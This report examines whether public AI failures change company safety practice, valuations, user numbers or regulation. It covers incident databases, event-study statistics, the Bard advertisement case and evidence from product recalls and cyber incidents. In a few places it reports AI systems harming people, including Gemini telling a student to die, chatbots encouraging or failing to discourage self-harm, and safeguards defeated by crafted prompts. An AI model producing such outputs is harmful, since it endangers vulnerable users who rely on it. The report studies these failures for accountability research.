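# Do public AI failures change company behaviour, valuations or regulation?

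## What is a public AI failure, and how could it change a company or a law?

A public AI failure is a publicly reported event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted in a way its maker did not intend. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Some years earlier, a social network's automatic translation turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them", and police arrested the user before anyone noticed the mistake. After such events, commentators often predict that the company will lose money, become more careful or face new laws. Researchers can check these predictions if they first agree on what counts as a failure.

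Some news about AI looks like a failure but isn't one. If researchers coax a model into giving dangerous advice during a test, the result is a laboratory finding, because they were looking for the flaw and the advice reaches nobody who might act on it. It becomes a failure only if the system reaches real people or real websites. An executive's warning that AI may become dangerous is not a failure either, because no system has yet done anything.

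Misuse by a customer is harder to separate from failure. If a fraudster clones a voice with a tool that works as sold, the tool has not failed. But if the maker's safeguards were missing or failed, and the product then produced the harmful material, the case is both a misuse and a failure. Where this line is drawn greatly affects how many incidents count as failures. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 499 reported incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. They found malicious use in 198, a failed safety guardrail in only 13, and weakness against prompts written to defeat the safeguards in 19.

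### Where the record of failures comes from

Most research on the subject starts from an incident database, which is a public collection of reported AI failures compiled mostly from news articles. Three such databases are in common use.

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID), modelled on aviation's shared record of accidents, which has helped make flying safe. The resemblance is loose, because aviation investigators work from flight logs and expert examinations, while the AIID collects links to articles. Anyone may submit a link, and human editors then sort the submissions into incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents there in the first half of 2026. These were based on 5,866 submissions, and 123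 named people had sent in 4,932 of those, mostly by passing on stories they had read.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also relies on manual review. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, drew on the repository when it held 1,478 entries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the largest collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software gathers clusters of news articles, and language models sort them. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents in the monitor and another 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident but have not. Because the software processes the news four days at a time, the monitor may count a story that returns to the papers a month later as a new incident.

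Definitions differ too. The AIID's editors accept an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. AIAAIC requires a sudden "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" that becomes public. Neither exactly matches the definition of a public AI failure, and the entries are looser than the definitions. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Of the twelve entries that fitted, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests and three were composite stories. One composite was built on a warning from the American Psychological Association and another on a statement by OpenAI. A count of entries therefore includes some tests and warnings as well as failures.

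The bigger difficulty is the cases that never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise an AI system as its source, record it, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and its definition must cover the case. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, one in 64 would reach the database. A chatbot in the United States that produces a shocking answer, goes viral and draws a statement from its maker will pass easily. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably will not, even if it harms far more people.

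Which AI failures become public depends largely on what reporters consider newsworthy. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that reporters favour novel and emotive stories, so technical misbehaviour that kills nobody tends to go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that slow-building harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report, while a single product can generate many entries. Companies also keep their incident reports private, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders therefore cannot analyse them.

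As a result, famous companies dominate the record. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three databases and removed duplicates and OECD entries without actual harm, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They could compare 1,901 of these with company filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of those 1,901 incidents. Companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 in their filings.

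This skew biases the evidence in opposite directions. The failures that newspapers cover most are also the most likely to frighten customers or attract a regulator, so a study that starts from a database will tend to overstate the effect of an ordinary failure. But the companies involved are enormous, which can hide an effect. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one misleading AI-generated image in Google Search may be too minor relative to Alphabet's total revenue to matter to investors, while the same event might put a start-up out of business.

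Counts over time are even less reliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that more public attention to AI produces more reports. Failures that have become routine, meanwhile, may get less coverage. Legislators also respond to public attention, so reported incidents and AI laws could rise together even if no failure had changed a vote.

### Four outcomes, and the routes to them

The predictions that follow a failure concern four outcomes:

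- **Safety practice and spending.** The company tests more, hires more safety staff, or restricts or withdraws a product. What counts is a substantive response, meaning a change in a product, budget, test or rule that outsiders can check, as opposed to an apology or a promise.
- **Company value.** The share price falls, or private investors pay less for a stake.
- **Number of users.** People stop using the product, or fewer start.
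- **Timing of regulation.** A law, order or enforcement action arrives sooner than it otherwise would have. Many AI rules were in preparation before any particular scandal, so the date is often more informative than the existence of the rule.

These need not move together. A company can lose users and change nothing, or rebuild a product while its share price climbs.

A public failure can change a company most directly through its customers. When people stop trusting a product, they cancel it, revenue falls, and managers have a reason to fix the fault. This only works if the people who are harmed or alarmed are paying customers, and with generative AI they often are not. For example, a woman can be harmed by a pornographic deepfake of her without being a customer of the company whose system made it. Li and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of the incidents they studied hurt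 people who had never interacted with the system.

Investors can react before any customer does. A share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it can fall on the day of the news if they foresee fines, lost sales or a delayed product. Executives who hold shares lose money immediately, and the company raises less from any new shares it sells. If investors expect no lasting effect on earnings, the price doesn't fall and the company faces no pressure from it, even if the failure did serious harm.

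Courts work more slowly but can impose costs that a company will want to avoid in future. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement of a privacy case in Illinois. But someone has to bring a claim, and the law shields some defendants. Allmendinger and colleagues note that platforms are largely free of liability for what third parties post, including deepfake scam advertisements.

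Officials can act against one company under existing law or write new rules for all companies. After an accident in October 2023, the driverless-taxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. The maximum fines in Europe are large. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and Britain's Ofcom can fine an online service up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue.

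The last route is through staff. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, who can object internally, talk to reporters or leave. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, with a public message that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The message set off a wave of public alarm. It was a warning, not a failure, but a failure could prompt the same kind of departure.

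Company filings give a rough idea of which harms affect companies through these routes. SEC rules require registered companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company that misleads investors may be legally liable. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether each company's filings covered the type of risk behind each of its incidents. The filings did so for 67% of system failures, such as errors, false output and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the supply of news.

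Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 illustrate the gap. The company's filings covered the type of risk behind Gemini's message to the student, but nothing in them matched the other incident, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The most likely explanation is that when harm is spread across a whole public, nobody is well placed to sue or to cancel. But Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures, not costs, so they cannot rule out that some of these harms were expensive and that companies kept quiet about it.

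### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a company starts building age checks for its chatbot in October and plans to launch them in the second week of March. On the first Monday in March, the chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, and the story leads the news. A week later, the company announces the age checks as planned. Almost every reader will conclude that the scandal caused the change, even though the same checks would have appeared on the same day without it.

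The effect of a public AI failure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, which is known as the counterfactual problem, so a change that follows a failure is only weak evidence that the failure caused it. A failure can also prompt a change that takes eighteen months, by which time no one connects the two. Outsiders seldom see the internal plans that would show whether a failure caused a change, and a company may find it convenient to look responsive or to look as if it had already planned the change.

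OpenAI's delayed IPO shows how easily this happens. In September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out selling shares to the public that year. Given everything happening with safety, he told *Fortune*, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". On its own, the remark makes the delay look like a result of the alarm. But Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, had reported on June 29 that the company was considering the same delay because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Both accounts may be true. The alarm may have turned a possibility into a decision, but it cannot have given OpenAI the idea.

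### Which companies have a share price

The effect of an AI failure is easier to measure when the company's shares trade on an exchange, because the share price records investors' reaction within hours. As of December 2026, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Tesla are publicly traded, and have been for as long as the databases have existed. Two more American companies joined them during the year. One was SpaceX, a "rocket and AI company" (Ruwitch, 2026, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*) that is behind the Grok chatbot. It began trading on June 12 at a price that valued it at $1.96 trillion (WTOP News, 2026, *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire*).

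Anthropic followed in November with an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The Chinese model makers Zhipu and MiniMax already had shares trading in Hong Kong by July, when Chan (2026) described early holders becoming free to sell in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*.

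OpenAI is still private. In June it filed confidentially for a listing, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its valuation at $852 billion. Two of the best-known Chinese developers are also private. Moonshot AI aims to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). DeepSeek aims to list in Shanghai in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026).

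Allmendinger and colleagues found that OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, but OpenAI has no share price. Anthropic also ranks high on their list, but its shares have traded for little more than two weeks. An event study, the usual method of isolating the effect of news on a share price, needs a longer record of ordinary days for comparison. The companies with long price histories earn most of their money from advertising, software, shopping or cars, so the effect of a chatbot failure is hard to detect in their share prices.

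Private companies have no public share price, and the substitutes for one are imprecise. Funding rounds set a valuation, but they can be months apart, and many other things happen in between. The share prices of a company's listed investors are another indicator. As Dina noted, the June report of a possible delay to OpenAI's listing pushed down the shares of SoftBank, a Japanese group that has invested heavily in OpenAI. But SoftBank owns many other assets, so its share price is only a rough guide to how OpenAI is doing.

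## How can the effect of a single failure be measured?

An event study estimates the effect of a failure by comparing how a company's shares moved around the day of the news with how they would probably have moved without it. According to a standard guide to the method, MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997), James Dolley published perhaps the first event study in 1933, on 95 stock splits, and the method had roughly its present form by the late 1960s.

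An event study relies on investors reacting within days. If they need months to work out what a failure means, the study will miss most of the effect.

### From a share price to an abnormal return

The researcher starts by choosing the event window, the days on which the news could have moved the share price. It normally includes the day of the announcement and the day after, because news that breaks after the exchange closes cannot affect the price until the next morning. Some researchers also include a few earlier days in case the news leaked.

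Next the researcher chooses an estimation period, a stretch of ordinary trading before the event window. MacKinlay mentions 120 days as one possibility and uses 250 in a study of earnings announcements. Over those days the researcher fits a straight line that relates the share's daily return to the market's:

R = a + b × Rm + error

In this equation, which economists call the market model, R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. The coefficient b, or beta, measures how strongly the share moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. The constant a is the share's average daily return when the market's return is zero, and is usually close to zero itself. The error is the part of the share's return that the market does not explain.

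The abnormal return (AR) on each day of the event window is then the actual return minus the return that the line predicts:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

Adding up the abnormal returns over the window gives the cumulative abnormal return (CAR).

The remaining step is a significance test. Share prices move every day for no visible reason, so the researcher divides the abnormal return by the standard deviation of the errors, which is the typical size of the share's unexplained movements on ordinary days. The result, called a t-value, falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 on only about one ordinary day in twenty, and researchers conventionally call values outside that range statistically significant. Because a and b are estimates, the true uncertainty is slightly larger than this standard deviation. The formula in *Normal Return Models* therefore multiplies the variance by the sum of one, one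 divided by the number of estimation days, and a term that grows when the market has an unusual day. With 120 estimation days, the second of these adds less than 1% to the variance.

A newly listed company has no estimation period. Anthropic's shares, for example, will not have 120 days of prices until about May 2027. Until then, a researcher could set a to zero and b to one, which subtracts the market's return from the share's. MacKinlay recommends this only when nothing better is possible, because it can bias the result.

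### Alphabet and the Bard advertisement

Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT when it announced a chatbot named Bard and published a promotional video on Monday, February 6, 2023. In the video, a user asked what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Bard answered that the telescope had taken the "very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) pointed out that a telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004.

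Reuters reported the mistake on Wednesday, February 8, the same day Google presented Bard at an event in Paris. Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell 7.68%, from $107.64 on Tuesday (MediaPost's *Google Bard's Public Mistake Worries Investors*) to $99.37 at Wednesday's close (*Did the Market Overreact to Google's Bard AI Presentation?*). Coulter and Bensinger's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* puts the loss of market value at $100 billion.

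The whole market also had a bad day. The S&P 500 fell 1.11%, as Valetkevitch (2023) reported in *Wall St falls after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink*. For Alphabet's beta, UConn's *Alphabet One Pager* (2023), a student fund's summary of the company, gives 1.09. If a is zero, the calculation runs:

- **Expected return:** 0 + 1.09 × (−1.11%) = −1.21%
- **Abnormal return:** −7.68% − (−1.21%) = −6.47%

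The market's own fall accounts for about a sixth of the headline loss, which leaves roughly $84 billion. The beta dates from two months after the failure, whereas a proper study would estimate it from the months before. The choice of beta makes little difference here because the market moved so little. A beta of 0.9 would give an abnormal return of −6.68%, and a beta of 1.3 would give −6.24%. If Alphabet's unexplained daily movements had a standard deviation of 1.5%, the t-value would be −4.3, far too large to attribute to ordinary daily variation.

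The choice of window matters much more. On Thursday the shares fell another 4.39% to close at $95.01, so the two-day fall was 11.7% before any adjustment for the market. But a window that opened on Tuesday would include a good day for Alphabet, which was leading the market up with Microsoft that afternoon (Ebrahim, 2023). *Wall Street rallies but trade choppy as investors digest Powell comments* (Mandl and Cherian, 2023) reported that the S&P 500 finished that day 1.29% higher. A careful researcher fixes the window before looking at the prices, because someone who has seen them can choose a window that makes the failure look more or less costly.

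### What else investors learned that week

Alphabet's abnormal return of −6.47% on February 8 means that something unusual happened to the company that day, but not necessarily that the telescope error caused it. *Event Studies*, a textbook chapter, lists three conditions for treating an abnormal return as the effect of an event: nobody anticipated the event, the model of normal returns is correct, and no other news about the company falls in the window. The Bard case does not clearly meet the third condition.

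Microsoft had held its own event on Tuesday, the day before the fall, to show a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's functions built in, and had already released that version to the public. Google's presentation on Wednesday included no details about how or when Bard would become part of its main search service, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). Coulter and Bensinger attributed the $100 billion loss to both the error and a company event that "failed to dazzle". Officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also warned of further interest rate rises on Wednesday. The effect of those warnings is easier to separate from that of the error, because they affected the whole market and the market model is designed to subtract such movements.

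Microsoft's launch is unlikely to explain the fall by itself, since Alphabet's shares were rising on the day of the launch. But investors may have waited for Google's reply before deciding that Microsoft was ahead. The effect of the Paris event is even harder to separate from that of the error, because the error came to light just before the presentation began. Minute-by-minute share prices would help a little in separating the two.

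Investors may have sold Google shares because they saw its mistake about exoplanets as a sign of its weak position against Microsoft. BusinessLIVE quoted Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, as saying that Google had been "scrambling" to catch up on search and had rushed its announcement. If so, the same mistake by a company without a strong rival might have had little effect on its share price. The $84 billion is best read as the value of everything that investors learned about Google's AI that day, including the error.

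Even a clean estimate would measure only investors' first judgement, which may be wrong. Ben-David and colleagues (2026), cited in *Event Studies*, found no correlation between the abnormal return when a corporate acquisition was announced and the value the deal later created.

### The smallest effect that one company's shares can show

The share price movement in the Bard case was at least easy to detect. Most failures produce far smaller movements, if any, and a simple calculation gives the size below which they can't be distinguished from ordinary fluctuations.

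Suppose again that a large technology company's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.5%. To be significant at the 5% level, a one-day abnormal return must exceed 1.96 × 1.5%, or 2.94%, in either direction. Alphabet was worth about $1.35 trillion shortly before the Bard error, so a one-day abnormal loss of less than about $40 billion would not have been statistically significant.

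A longer window makes the effect of a failure harder to measure, because each extra day adds random movements. The standard deviation of the total movement grows with the square root of the number of days.

| Event window | Standard deviation | Smallest significant effect | For a company worth $1 trillion | For a company worth $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.50% | 2.9% | $29 billion | $88 billion |
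| 3 days | 2.60% | 5.1% | $51 billion | $153 billion |
| 5 days | 3.35% | 6.6% | $66 billion | $197 billion |
| 11 days | 4.97% | 9.8% | $98 billion | $293 billion |

An effect must be even larger than these figures to be detected reliably. If the true effect is exactly 2.94%, random movement will push the measured return below the threshold half the time. An effect must be about 2.8 standard deviations, or 4.2%, to have an 80% chance of being detected in one day. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is $126 billion.

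When a study of one failure at a giant company reports "no significant effect", it has ruled out only an enormous loss. For example, if the measured abnormal return is −0.5% and the standard deviation is 1.5%, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of 2.4%. For a giant company, that range includes both no loss and a loss of tens of billions of dollars.

### Averaging over many incidents

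Researchers can detect smaller effects by averaging over many failures, because the random movements partly cancel. If the failures are independent, the uncertainty of the average falls in proportion to the square root of their number, so an uncertainty of 1.5% for one failure would fall to 0.15% for a hundred. Event studies of product recalls and of AI failures both rely on this averaging.

Clustering and event-induced variance can both distort the calculation. Clustering occurs when several failures happen in the same week or the companies all belong to one industry, so their shares tend to move together for reasons unrelated to the failures. Ten companies that fall together in a bad week for technology shares provide much less evidence than ten that each fall in a different week. Event-induced variance means that share prices move more than usual after bad news. Some companies drop sharply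 and others recover or even rise, as investors argue about what the news means. A test that takes its standard deviation from quiet days then understates the noise. For example, a fall of 3.5% gives a t-value of −2.3 if the standard deviation is 1.5%, but only −1.2 if the news has doubled it to 3%.

In *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (2025), Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali studied 776 news reports of cyber incidents at American companies between 2012 and 2022, taken from RepRisk, a firm that tracks bad news about companies. They modelled normal returns using the market's return, the difference in returns between small and large companies, and the difference between cheap and expensive shares. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the news (t = −2.16) and −0.30% over three days (t = −2.22). They translated the one-day figure into a loss of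 $309 million per incident.

In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues filtered 106,248 headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 companies. The average three-day loss was 0.89% in a model that doesn't adjust for the market's movement, and 0.74% in the same three-factor model Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali used. Neither average was distinguishable from zero after they corrected the test for clustering and event-induced variance. The t-value went from −1.95 to −0.16 for the 0.89% loss, and from −1.86 to −0.70 for the 0.74% loss.

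Even before the corrections, the losses fell just short of significance at the ordinary 5% level, with a t-value of −1.95, although Maréchal and colleagues write that they were significant "well below the 1% level". A subset of 126 incidents at 48 companies shows the effect of each correction more clearly. The uncorrected t-value there was −2.58. Allowing for correlation between companies gave −2.10, which is still significant, and also allowing for event-induced variance gave −1.23, which is not.

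The average correlation between the companies' unexplained returns was only 0.012, but even a small correlation matters when there are many companies. The correction for it multiplies the uncertainty by the square root of 1 + (n − 1) × r, where n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation. This factor is 1.25 for 48 companies and would be 2.6 for 500 companies with the same correlation. The correction may be too strict for incidents scattered over ten years, since the same market events don't affect returns after an attack in 2014 and another in 2021. The correction for event-induced variance doesn't have that weakness, and it made the larger difference.

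The most obvious reason the two studies reached different conclusions is that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali had more than four times as many incidents, which allowed them to detect a smaller average loss. The three-day returns in their sample had a standard deviation of 3.80%. Dividing that by the square root of 776 gives a standard error of 0.14%, so an average loss of 0.30% is just statistically significant. With 167 incidents and the same spread, the average loss would have needed to reach 0.58% to be significant.

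They also do not mention correcting for clustering or event-induced variance. If the true uncertainty were only 14% larger than they calculated, the three-day loss would no longer be statistically significant.

The incidents also differed. Of the 776 reports, 584 concerned companies that had already suffered an attack, and those companies' shares fell by only 0.14% on average over three days. For the 192 first-time attacks, the average fall was 0.79%. Maréchal and colleagues kept only the first headline about an incident and, for most companies, required at least two months between incidents. The news in their sample was therefore probably more surprising, which would explain why they found a larger average loss.

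Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali calculated the $309 million by multiplying the average one-day fall of 0.15% by the average company's market value of $206 billion, not by averaging actual losses. A few very large companies raise that average market value. When a widely read outlet reported the attack, small companies lost 0.79% over three days, while large ones lost only 0.06%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Applying the same percentage to every company therefore probably overstates the dollar loss. Maréchal and colleagues give a median of $123 million per incident, which is less sensitive to very large companies but still rests on their uncorrected estimate.

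An average near zero can also hide a minority of costly incidents. Maréchal and colleagues found that data breaches cost companies about 1.3% of their value, the only statistically significant loss among eleven incident types. Investors plausibly care more about stolen customer data than about a hijacked Twitter account. But testing eleven types will quite often produce one significant result by chance, so the finding needs to be checked on a new sample.

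### When the benchmark reacts to the same news

The calculations so far assume that the failure does not affect the market index. This is doubtful for AI companies, because a few of them make up a large part of the index and news about one changes what investors think of the others. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes how the resulting error can go in either direction.

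In July 2020, the chipmaker Intel announced a delay to its next generation of chips. Its shares fell, and those of its rival AMD rose. An index of chipmakers that included AMD therefore did better than it would have without Intel's news. A model using that index would predict too high a return for Intel, so Intel's abnormal return would look worse than it was. The opposite can happen when rivals' shares move in the same direction. In June 2021, American regulators approved an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, and shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, also rose. Lilly's rise would lift an index that included it, so Biogen's abnormal return would look too small.

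An AI failure could raise or lower rivals' share prices. Investors might buy rivals' shares because they expect customers to switch chatbots, or sell shares across the industry because they fear new rules. A researcher who uses rivals as the benchmark therefore can't know in advance whether the comparison will overstate or understate the failure's effect.

A large company's fall also lowers the index it is compared with, which makes its abnormal return look smaller. Valetkevitch noted that Alphabet was the biggest drag on both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq on the day of the Bard error. If Alphabet made up 4% of the S&P 500, its fall accounted for about 0.3 percentage points of the index's 1.11% decline. Removing Alphabet from the index would then change its abnormal return from −6.47% to about −6.8%, a difference of about $4 billion. That hardly matters beside a loss of $84 billion, but it would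 matter for a subtler failure that lowered the share prices of several large technology companies at once.

AI news can also affect the share prices of companies that do not make AI models. In February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic, then a private company, introduced a tool for legal work. If one of those publishers had had its own AI failure that week, an index of publishers would have been a poor guide to how its shares would have moved without the failure.

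Johannesson and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with different benchmarks, for instance by leaving out the affected rivals, using only a broad market index, or examining prices within the day. If the results agree, the benchmark is probably not the problem. However, an index without the closest rivals usually explains less of a share's ordinary movement, and the extra noise makes small effects harder to detect.

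### Users, spending and laws

Share prices are well suited to measuring the effect of a single failure because they change every few seconds and a market index provides a ready-made prediction of how the price would have moved without the failure. Chatbot user numbers, company spending on safety and the dates of laws have neither advantage, so researchers have to build the prediction themselves.

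The simplest way is an interrupted time series. The researcher fits a trend to the outcome before the failure, extends it past the failure and compares it with what happened. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and has been gaining a million a week. Ten weeks after a scandal it has 106 million. On the earlier trend it would have had 110 million, so the estimated effect is a loss of 4 million, even though user numbers grew. This estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed in those ten weeks. If the scandal broke in early June, for instance, some of the missing users may be students on holiday.

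A researcher can remove the effect of the holidays by using a comparison product that they also affect. In a difference-in-differences study, the researcher subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. If the affected chatbot gained 6 million users and a similar one without a scandal gained 10 million in the same ten weeks, the estimated effect is again a loss of 4 million. *Event Study* notes that the key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that the two products would have changed by the same amount without the failure. Nobody can observe that, but it is more believable if the two grew at the same pace for a year beforehand.

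Using the closest rival as the comparison can distort the estimate, because departing users are most likely to go there, even though it has the same kind of users and the same seasonal patterns. Suppose that 3 million of the 4 million lost users switched to the rival. It then gains 13 million users instead of 10 million, and the estimate becomes 6 million minus 13 million, a loss of 7 million. This counts the switchers twice, once when they leave and again when they arrive. If the scandal instead puts people off chatbots altogether and the rival gains only 8 million, the estimated loss shrinks to 2 million. Comparing Intel's share price with AMD's raises the same problem.

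A better comparison might be a product that has the same seasonal pattern of use but that people would not use instead of a chatbot, such as a study app that students use in term time. Another possibility is the same chatbot in countries where the scandal got little coverage, provided the company did not change the product everywhere in response.

When no single product is a good match, researchers can combine several into a synthetic control. They choose weights, such as 50% of one app, 30% of another and 20% of a third, so that the mixture closely tracks the affected product before the failure. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeat the analysis for each comparison product as if it had suffered the failure, and see whether the real gap is unusually large. This test needs many comparison products. With 19, the strongest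 possible result is that the real gap is the largest of 20, which would happen by chance 5% of the time. With only five rival AI companies, that figure rises to 17%. Combining rivals also doesn't correct for users who switch between products.

A failure's effect on safety spending is hard to measure, mainly because data is scarce. Companies publish accounts at most four times a year and rarely list safety as a separate item, so a trend would take years to establish, and by then the industry may have changed completely.

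The effect on laws is even harder to measure. Researchers could compare American states, but a national scandal reaches legislators in all of them, so there is no unaffected group. They could also count the bills introduced each month before and after a failure, but other events influence the count too. For a single law, drafts and committee records are often more useful than statistics. If a clause appears in a draft written before the failure, the failure cannot have inspired it, though it may have helped win the votes to pass it.

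## What did product recalls do to other industries?

Of the events economists have studied at length, product recalls most closely resemble public AI failures. A company announces that something it sold is faulty, then repairs, replaces or withdraws it. The announcement has a date, and the fault is usually the company's own. Most of the research concerns American cars. A 1966 law requires carmakers to remedy any safety defect they know about, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can force a recall if they refuse. By 1982, recalls had covered more than 82 million American-made vehicles, according to *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988).

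### How much shareholders lose

The argument over shareholders' losses began with *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), which found that shareholders lost far more from car and drug recalls than the direct cost of the recalls. Its car sample covered 116 major recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. The companies' shares fell by an average of 0.81% between the day before the news and the day after. Marcus and Bromiley put this loss at nearly seven times the direct cost of the recall, while *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) puts it at twelve times. By either estimate, most of the loss was reputational. Shares in competing companies fell too, so investors may have read a recall as bad news about the whole industry.

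The measured fall in share price can understate the cost of a recall, because investors expect some recalls. Suppose they think a recall has probability p and would cost the company C. The share price already includes an expected loss of pC, so the announcement removes only (1 − p)C. Jarrell and Peltzman set p at 10%, and the adjustment hardly changed their results. It would matter far more for a company whose chatbot fails every few weeks. If investors had put the chance of a failure at 80%, the failure would lower the company's market value by only a fifth of its cost.

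Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalysed the car data in a reply with the same main title. They removed recalls with confounding events and found no significant effect on the companies' shares. Such events were common. *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) found that on 64% of the days when the *Wall Street Journal* reported a recall, it also carried another story about the same company.

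Removing recalls that coincided with other news makes a real loss harder to detect. In Bromiley and Marcus's sample of 91 recalls, the average two-day loss was 0.64%, with a standard error of about 0.28% and a t-value of −2.3. If they had kept only the 36% of recalls without other news, and the average loss had stayed the same, the standard error would have risen to 0.46% and the t-value would have been −1.4. A null result after this filtering may mean that the recalls did no damage, or that too few remained to detect a loss.

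The average losses for cars are in fact surprisingly similar across studies:

| Study | Car recalls | Days counted | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 116, from 1967–81 | 3 | 0.81% |
| Marcus and Bromiley | 119, from eight years between 1967 and 1983 | 2 | 0.72% |
| Bromiley and Marcus | 91 without earlier press reports, from the same eight years | 2 | 0.64% |
| Bernon and colleagues | 150, from 2005–14 | 3 | 0.78% |

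The middle two samples overlap heavily, so they count as little more than one study. *Product recalls* (Bernon, Bastl and colleagues, 2018) used newer recalls from around the world and still found nearly the same figure as Jarrell and Peltzman.

It is less clear whether the loss lasts. Bromiley and Marcus found that the shares rebounded about a week after the announcement, gaining 1.11% on the sixth and seventh trading days, and argued that this cancelled most of the damage. Their daily figures from the day before the recall to the seventh day after it add up to a gain of 0.07%. But the shares fell for the next three days, bringing the total by the tenth day to a loss of about 0.7%, slightly more than the initial fall. Random movement over so many days is large enough that the true effect could be zero or a loss twice that size, so the data do not establish either a recovery or a lasting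 loss.

Losses also varied widely between companies and periods. In the 1988 sample, Chrysler's shares fell by 1.09% on the day of a recall and General Motors' by only 0.06%. Chrysler came close to bankruptcy in the late 1970s, when any extra cost was alarming. In the 1989 sample, the only period with a significant loss was 1977–78, when NHTSA was enforcing the law vigorously and Ford was being criticised over its Pinto. Investors seem to punish a recall more if the company is weak or the regulator is strict. Neither condition applies to a failure by a rich technology company that no regulator is pursuing.

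*The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth* (Davidson and Worrell, 1992) also reports shareholder losses outside the car industry, which were larger when the company had to replace the product or refund the purchase price. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 recalls announced by American agencies between 1990 and 2014, reports losses that were significant at the announcement but not later. Rivals' shares briefly rose in that sample, whereas Jarrell and Peltzman found that they fell. Both results are plausible, because a recall can send customers to a competitor or make them suspicious of every company that sells the same product.

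Bernon and colleagues made the widest comparison, covering 296 recalls in several industries. Shareholders lost an average of 1.87% over three days, but the median loss was only 0.22%. The average loss was $363 million, the median was $56 million and the largest was $37 billion. A few disasters account for most of the average. If AI failures follow the same pattern, a typical one will cost shareholders almost nothing, and a study without a disaster in its sample will miss most of the risk.

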